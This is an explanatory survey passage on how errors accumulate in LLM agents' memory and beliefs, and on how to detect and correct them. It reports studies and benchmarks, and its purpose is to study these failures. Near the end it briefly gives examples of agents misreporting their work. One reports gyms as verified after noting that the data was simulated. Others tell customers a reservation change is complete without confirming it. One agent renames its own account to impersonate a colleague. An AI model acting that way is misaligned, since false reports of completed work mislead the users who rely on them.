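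These results show that stored guidance can hurt, but not that agents reproducing past errors is the reason. Wang and colleagues looked for the cycle by flagging lessons that were associated with lower success when agents retrieved them. In most of the six settings, lessons derived from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. That might reflect inherited errors, but it could also happen if agents retrieved both lessons mainly in difficult tasks.

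Discarding every lesson also discards the good ones. In one test, an agent completed 23% of 30 tasks in simulated apps without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with incorrect ones. The correct lessons helped much more than the incorrect ones hurt. Anti-Persistence also does not fully break the cycle, because bad temporary guidance can still influence a run whose record the agent keeps.

### A simple model of where the error settles

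An agent that keeps adding notes may correct old errors while introducing new ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, describe the balance with a short equation. Let V be the average error, γ the share of it that each update corrects, and ν the new error that each update adds:

next V = (1 − γ)V + ν

The error stops changing when the amount corrected, γV, equals the amount added, ν. This happens at

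V = ν / γ

For example, V could be the share of memory entries that are wrong. If each update corrects 10% of the existing errors and adds new errors equal to 2% of all entries, V settles at 0.02/0.10, or 20%.

| Updates | Starting with no errors | Starting with 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 13% | 34% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% |

A clean start delays the errors but does not change their final level. Halving the rate of new errors or doubling the rate of correction would reduce that level to 10%. With no correction, the error would grow by 2 points at every update, as in dead reckoning with a constant fault.

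Error reproduction, in which old errors create new ones, makes the balance worse. If errors create new ones at half the rate the agent corrects them, the net correction rate falls from 10% to 5% and V settles at 40%. If they create new ones as fast as the agent corrects them, V never settles.

The model holds both rates constant and describes an average over many runs, so a single agent could do better or worse. Chen and colleagues prove that V will not end up above ν/γ if updates always correct at least the share γ and add at most ν on average. For the error to stay near that level, harmful notes must also keep arriving and correction must not speed up. Researchers can test this by recording the error before and after many updates.

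The agent cannot always reduce ν by reading its notes more carefully. Suppose it writes that a server accepts at most five requests a minute. That sentence could be true of one server and false of another, but a reviewer who sees only the agent's text would make the same decision about both, and so could not reliably reduce the error for both. Sending a sixth request within the minute would settle the question. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, which applies even to a perfect reader.

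Notes often contain some clues about whether they are right. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents that reviewed their own text accepted 34.5% of harmful notes and 72.8% of helpful ones. Agents that tested each note's effect on the task accepted 6.2% of harmful notes and 85.4% of helpful ones.

They also tried the method on 500 real software bugs, with two agents running Kimi K2.5. The pair fixed 58.4% when it kept every note and 72.2% when it kept only notes that passed a check. However, according to the paper, the same test suite both checked the notes and measured success, which favours the checked version. A single agent without shared notes had already scored 70.8% in a public result.

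### What repeated summarising loses

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* uses the term *semantic drift* for the distortion of facts as an agent repeatedly summarises them. Several experiments have since measured the effects of this rewriting.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without a memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write general lessons from them as its memory. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 52.6% after ten rounds when it rewrote the memory after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it wrote the memory from all the solutions at once.

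Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the fall in accuracy, because some of those successes may have been lucky. In ten repeated runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting.

Newer models also declined when they could decide for themselves what to keep, revise or delete:

| Model | Without memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
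|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues found that models combined lessons from unrelated puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A rule that works for one kind of puzzle then interferes with others. At first, all four models in the table did better with memory than without it, so a test that stopped at the peak would have missed the later decline.

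Compacting the context causes similar losses. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent collected twelve facts from a long document while repeatedly summarising its working memory. At the end it recalled 33–56% of them, compared with about 95% when it could still retrieve the original text. The two methods looked equally good in a single-turn test.

*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent was given ten facts in a file, and the file was then deleted. Of the agent's later summaries, 106 contained none of the facts. Two contained all ten, after one of the agent's searches happened to bring the facts back into its context, but they were gone again one summary later.

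*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that three rounds of summarising preserved 62.0% of general knowledge, but only 31.5% of facts about particular events and 36.3% of corrections to how the agent should work. An agent that forgets a correction may repeat the mistake.

An agent can sometimes tell that it has lost a fact. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) compressed 2,000 facts about medicines to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked Claude about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and said that the other 60% were missing. The danger is greater when a summary loses an update but keeps the value that the update replaced, because the agent then has an answer and no reason to think that anything is missing.

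### Storing more than one explanation

An agent that keeps its original records can reconsider a conclusion later, but it needs a reason to do so. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service time out. The agent records that the service has failed and stops using it, so if the service was only busy, the agent will never find out.

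Their system, BeliefMem, can store both explanations, each with a number between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports it. When new evidence of strength d supports an explanation with the number p, the system calculates

new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

and caps the result at 0.99. Suppose "the service has failed" starts at 0.7 and three more timeouts each have a strength of 0.5. The number rises to 0.85, 0.93 and then 0.96. The agent also sees "the service is busy" with its own number, so it may try again. If a later request succeeds, BeliefMem cuts the number for "has failed" to 0.25.

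The formula treats every timeout as independent evidence. If all the timeouts came from one busy hour, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the confidence score rises too far. The mapping filter similarly became overconfident by counting repeated readings as new information about heading. The fixed cut to 0.25 helps the agent abandon a wrong conclusion quickly, but it also means one misleading observation can undermine a well-supported correct conclusion. A language model supplies the strengths, and Liao and colleagues stress that the numbers are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

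BeliefMem completed 58.7% of household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, compared with 54.0% for the next-best memory system and 22.4% for an agent with no memory. A version of BeliefMem that stored only single conclusions completed 28.7%. The gap between the two versions probably overstates the value of keeping alternatives, because other systems that store single conclusions did much better than that version.

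Liao and colleagues also deliberately put wrong conclusions into the memory, then supplied both accurate and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the wrong entries as a memory with single conclusions, and needed 4.75 steps on average.

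## Agents that record and check an explicit belief about their state

BeliefMem revises individual conclusions as evidence comes in. Other agents keep a structured record of their whole situation, and a model checks it after every step. *Beyond Memory* describes one such agent, PoS (Progression of States).

### One step of the loop

PoS's record, which the paper calls a belief, contains the goal, a description of the world and a list of gaps. The description covers the objects that matter to the task, their condition and how they relate. Each condition or relation has a source and a level of confidence. Each gap is something the agent still has to find out or change.

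Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has to heat a mug and put it on a desk. According to its belief, the mug is on the counter and the microwave is closed. The agent does not yet know where the desk is, and the mug is still cold. A step then works as follows:

1. The agent chooses the gap most worth working on, here the cold mug, and stays with it until the mug is hot.
2. It chooses an action based on the belief, such as opening the microwave.
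3. The simulation replies that the microwave is open, and the agent drafts an updated belief.
4. The *Belief Sentinel*, a separate call to the same language model, audits the changed entries. It looks for entries that contradict each other, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for entries that contradict what the agent has observed.
5. The agent weighs the Sentinel's objections against the evidence, revises the draft and saves it.

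The agent has the last word, so it can overrule a correct objection.

An agent with a consistent belief can still go round in circles, so PoS also calculates a health score over the last eight steps:

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of gaps open at the start of the window that stay open throughout it. S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the belief returns to an earlier version. PoS calculates the score separately for the two kinds of gap and uses the lower one. Recovery starts when that score is 0.25 or less.

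Suppose the agent has four things to change, has changed none of them, and has made no progress in six of the eight steps. If its belief has not been repeating, the health score is 1 − 1 × 0.75, or 0.25, and recovery starts. If it had completed one of the four changes, the score would be 0.44 and the agent would carry on as before. With two completed, this score could not fall below 0.5 in that window, however little progress the agent made on the other two.

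The recovery instruction depends on the pattern. An agent whose belief has stopped changing must not repeat the same action, and one that is cycling must break the cycle. If the belief keeps changing without affecting the current gap, the agent must return to that gap. PoS also specifies whether the agent should look for new evidence or change something.

In one test, an agent could not tell whether a slow inventory service was waiting for its database or busy with its own processing. It kept searching the logs without learning more. At step 22, PoS detected this and required evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. After three more actions that achieved little, the agent found that processor activity had risen during the incident. It concluded that the service was busy with its own processing and submitted the correct diagnosis, although the processor data alone did not prove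 it.

### What the checks add and what they cost

*Beyond Memory* tests PoS on 134 household tasks, 525 office and data tasks, 103 online service failures and 604 medical cases. The table gives success rates in percent with the model Qwen3.7-Plus. The second row shows the best result for each kind of task among four other ways of managing an agent's history.

| Method | Household | Office and data | Service failures | Medical |
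|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7 | 43.6 | 24.3 | 38.9 |
| Best other method | 72.4 | 52.6 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| PoS | 88.8 | 56.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| PoS without consistency checks | 73.9 | 44.6 | 31.1 | 44.5 |
| PoS without recovery | 73.1 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 42.4 |

When PoS recorded its belief but did not check it for consistency, it did barely better on the office tasks than an agent that read its full history. The checks made little difference in medicine, where many wrong diagnoses came from agents that had the right information but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. On service failures, PoS was no better than the full-history agent at finding the faulty component, but it identified the type of fault more often (39.8% against 26.2%).

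Stronger models had less to gain on the easier tasks. With GLM-5.3, PoS completed 130 of the 134 household tasks and the best other method completed 128, a difference that could be due to chance. On service failures, PoS still led by about 9 percentage points.

PoS used 1.8 million tokens per service failure, about five times as many as the agent with the full history. Nearly half went to the Sentinel. Dropping the consistency checks cut token use by 36% but lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The experiments did not compare methods at equal token use, so a simpler agent that made several attempts might have done better with the same number of tokens. They also scored only the final result, so they do not show how closely the beliefs matched the true state.

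### Do words like "probable" match the facts?

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's beliefs with the truth in *Agent-BRACE*. They trained one small model to maintain a list of claims and another to choose actions based on that list, without seeing the full history. Each claim carries one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown.

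An agent that recorded an explicit belief about its state, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, succeeded 79.3% of the time across three kinds of text adventure game. A similar agent trained to act directly on its history succeeded 74.0% of the time, though it did better than the first agent in the cooking games. When the first agent could describe its belief only as "confirmed" or "unknown", its success rate fell to 65.3%, so the degrees of certainty in between were useful.

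Singh and colleagues tested the labels by converting them into probabilities, such as 1 for "confirmed", 0.5 for "possible" and 0 for "unknown". They then calculated the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if false). A perfect score is 0, and giving every claim a probability of 50% scores 0.25. The agent's score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than 0.25, so the converted labels were less accurate than a constant 50%, although the paper describes the score as well below 0.25.

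The conversion of labels to probabilities may partly explain this result. Claims labelled "unknown" were true 68% of the time in the first five steps and 54% of the time in steps 10 to 15, but the conversion gives them a probability of 0, as if they were certainly false. When 68% of them are true, each adds an average of 0.68 to the score, compared with 0.25 if "unknown" were converted to 50%. Some may also have been statements such as "the cookbook's location is unknown", which can be true without revealing where the cookbook is.

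The strongest labels were much more accurate. "Confirmed" claims were true at least 95% of the time, and "almost certain" ones at least 91%. An agent that relies on many confirmed claims can still go wrong, because ten independent claims that each have a 95% chance of being true have only a 60% chance of all being true. The accuracy figures also depend on a language model that compared the claims with the game's actual state. The same model helped score the beliefs during training, so the agent may have learned to share some of its mistakes.

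### Can a model find its own error?

A model can find an error in its recorded state by rereading its context only if the context contains evidence of the error. If one note gives a balance of $40 and a later receipt shows a payment of $15, the model can tell that the recorded balance is outdated. But if a tool wrongly reported that a file was saved and nothing in the context contradicts it, rereading cannot reveal the error, because the context would look the same if the file had been saved.

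Models often miss errors even when the evidence is available. Tyen and colleagues, cited in *BiVerify* (2026), found that models often fail to locate a reasoning error but can correct it when told where it is. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working on software, computer tasks and science. After making a mistake, the agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake.

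Telling an agent to be careful may not help. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed 60.6% of the wrong values without an instruction to check every result, and 59.6% with it.

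The best argument for self-checking is that a well-designed procedure can make better use of evidence the agent already has. PoS's Sentinel runs on the same model as the agent and makes no observations of its own, yet its consistency checks improved performance by up to 15 percentage points. Training can help too. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes CURE, a method that trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers and improves its results without an outside critic. Models may also contain more information about their errors than their answers show. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which classifiers using a model's internal activations distinguished true statements from false ones with 60–80% accuracy.

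Models have corrected their mistakes more reliably with outside evidence than without it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares results from arithmetic, common-sense reasoning, planning and coding. Self-correction without outside feedback gave mixed results and often made answers worse, while a reliable checker or a stronger source of feedback helped in every comparison. For example, GPT-4, now an old model, repaired code successfully 33.3% of the time with its own feedback and 52.6% with a person's. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cautions that gains from outside feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

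Feedback from the environment can make up for poor self-monitoring. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents doing other computer tasks noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck without such feedback. Tests can also filter out bad notes, as in experiments by Chen and colleagues.

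A second model can be a poor source of outside evidence. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in a failed run. The best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-task runs. Scout, a model of only 4 billion parameters that they trained for this purpose, did better. Compared with a single attempt by the same agent, having Scout choose among several raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of command-line tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of real software bugs. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts to choose from, but Scout also chose better than any of the leading models.

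### Where errors enter long tasks

A developer choosing a check needs to know where errors usually begin. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by adding necessary subtasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs from agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success rates changed little with the first few added subtasks, then dropped sharply at a task length that differed between settings.

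A judge model sorted the failures into seven types. Of these failures, 72.5% arose during the run from missed changes in the environment, misread instructions, planning errors or mistakes inherited from earlier steps. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgotten constraints or false assumptions, which HORIZON attributes to the agent's design.

Wrong state estimates occur on both sides of this division, so the 72.5% is not an estimate of how often drift occurs. In one example of a missed change, a command failed for lack of permission, but the agent assumed it had worked and issued more commands that depended on it. In an example of inherited error, a database agent mistakenly left deleted records in an early table, and every later analysis reused it. In an example of a false assumption, an agent decided which files the user owned without checking. The sorting is also somewhat subjective.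 On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two experts agreed at 0.61 on 40 failed runs, and the judge agreed with one human annotator at 0.84.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, instead traced individual errors from their origin to the final failure. In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for Alex to reply.

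In an analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, the error usually began in the plan or in what the agents believed. In the larger of the two datasets, which supplied 88 runs, the typical error began 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Agents often changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

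These figures do not show how often agents correct themselves, because the sample contains only failures. An agent that noticed its mistake and fixed it would probably have succeeded, so its run would not have been included.

The study also judged which controls could have reached each error:

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% |
| Requirements and permissions fixed at the start | 67% |
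| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| Rule for stopping when progress stalls | 40% |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

Claude made all these judgements, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The 74% therefore means only that a judge could have seen the problem, and it might still not have recognised it. The leading models that Rahman and colleagues tested usually failed to find the first mistake, even when given the whole run.

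### Testing a detector

An experimenter can measure how well a detector works by inserting known errors into some runs and leaving others clean. The detector must not see the list of inserted errors, so *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) keeps it in a separate file. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also gives every system it compares the same set of random seeds, so that they face matched faults.

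The experimenter should report four results:

- **Missed detections:** the share of inserted errors that raise no alarm.
- **False alarms:** the share of clean steps that raise one.
- **Delay:** the number of steps from the error to the alarm, and whether the agent used the wrong information in between.
- **Recovery:** the share of runs in which the agent corrects its record and completes the task.

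In Kraishan's experiment, agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with plausible wrong values, but also in 26.8% of clean trials in which the tool call had succeeded. Without that baseline, agents would seem better at detecting wrong values than they were. The baseline excludes clean trials in which the simulated tools produced genuine errors, such as a failed login, because reporting a genuine error is not a false alarm. Agents reported a problem in 90% of those trials.

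Measuring recovery also requires a comparison with clean runs. Two clean runs of the same task by the same model reached the same final state only 63.3% of the time. After a plausible wrong value, agents matched a clean run 60.4% of the time, so ordinary variation accounts for most of the mismatches. An experimenter therefore needs several clean runs of each task. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 8 to 13, along with 15 to 25 faulty ones. Kraishan's measure also covers only the state of the simulated systems, so an agent could reach the right final state and still give the user a wrong number.

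A missed error counts against an agent's judgement only if the agent had a chance to notice it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on airline and shop customer service. In one kind of fault, the tool reported that a reservation had changed when it had not. An agent could discover this by reading the reservation again, but some did so only after telling the customer that the change was complete. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a planted error and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs.

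He and colleagues also set conditions for what counts as contradicting evidence. It must concern the same item and request, come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, and be unaffected by the planted error. It must also be enough to refute the error using only what the agent can see.

### When most alarms are false

A detector can catch nearly every error and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's steps are corrupted, and a check catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the clean steps. In 10,000 steps, the result would be:

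| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted steps | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clean steps | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |

About 18% of the alarms (45 of 244) are correct. Catching every corrupted step would raise that share to 20%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 82%.

False alarms do little harm if the agent responds by rereading a file, but they can do serious harm if it responds by deleting a correct entry. To reduce false alarms, the agent can confirm each alarm with a second check. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 91% of confirmed alarms are right, but the two checks together catch only 81% of the errors. If both checks use the same model and the same notes, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and the benefit will be smaller.

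### What the benchmarks leave unmeasured

This calculation requires the rate at which errors occur in ordinary use. Studies that insert errors cannot measure that rate because the experimenter chooses how often errors occur. Kraishan, for example, planned a fault in four of every five trials. The benchmark by Rahman and colleagues uses natural mistakes, which people located by hand in long runs. It tests whether a judge can find the first mistake afterwards, but not whether an alarm at the time of the mistake would have changed what the agent did.

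Delay is also hard to measure. Kraishan scored only what the agent wrote immediately after the faulty result, so an agent that noticed the error ten steps later was counted as missing it. He et al. recorded the order of events, but found that automated analysis could not reliably identify when an agent first relied on the error.

The faults in Kraishan's study also occurred only once per run, and the tools worked normally afterwards, so the study does not test for gradual drift, such as a stock count that falls one item further behind after every delivery. The 95 failed runs reveal little about recovery outside the agent's own records, because in 92 of them no action affected a shared or outside system.

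The experiments on explicit beliefs have a similar gap. *Beyond Memory* measures whether PoS completes its tasks, and *Agent-BRACE* compares the agent's claims with the truth, but neither plants a wrong entry in an otherwise accurate belief. An experimenter could make one well-supported entry false halfway through a run, then record whether the Sentinel flags the error, how many steps that takes and whether the agent then corrects the entry.
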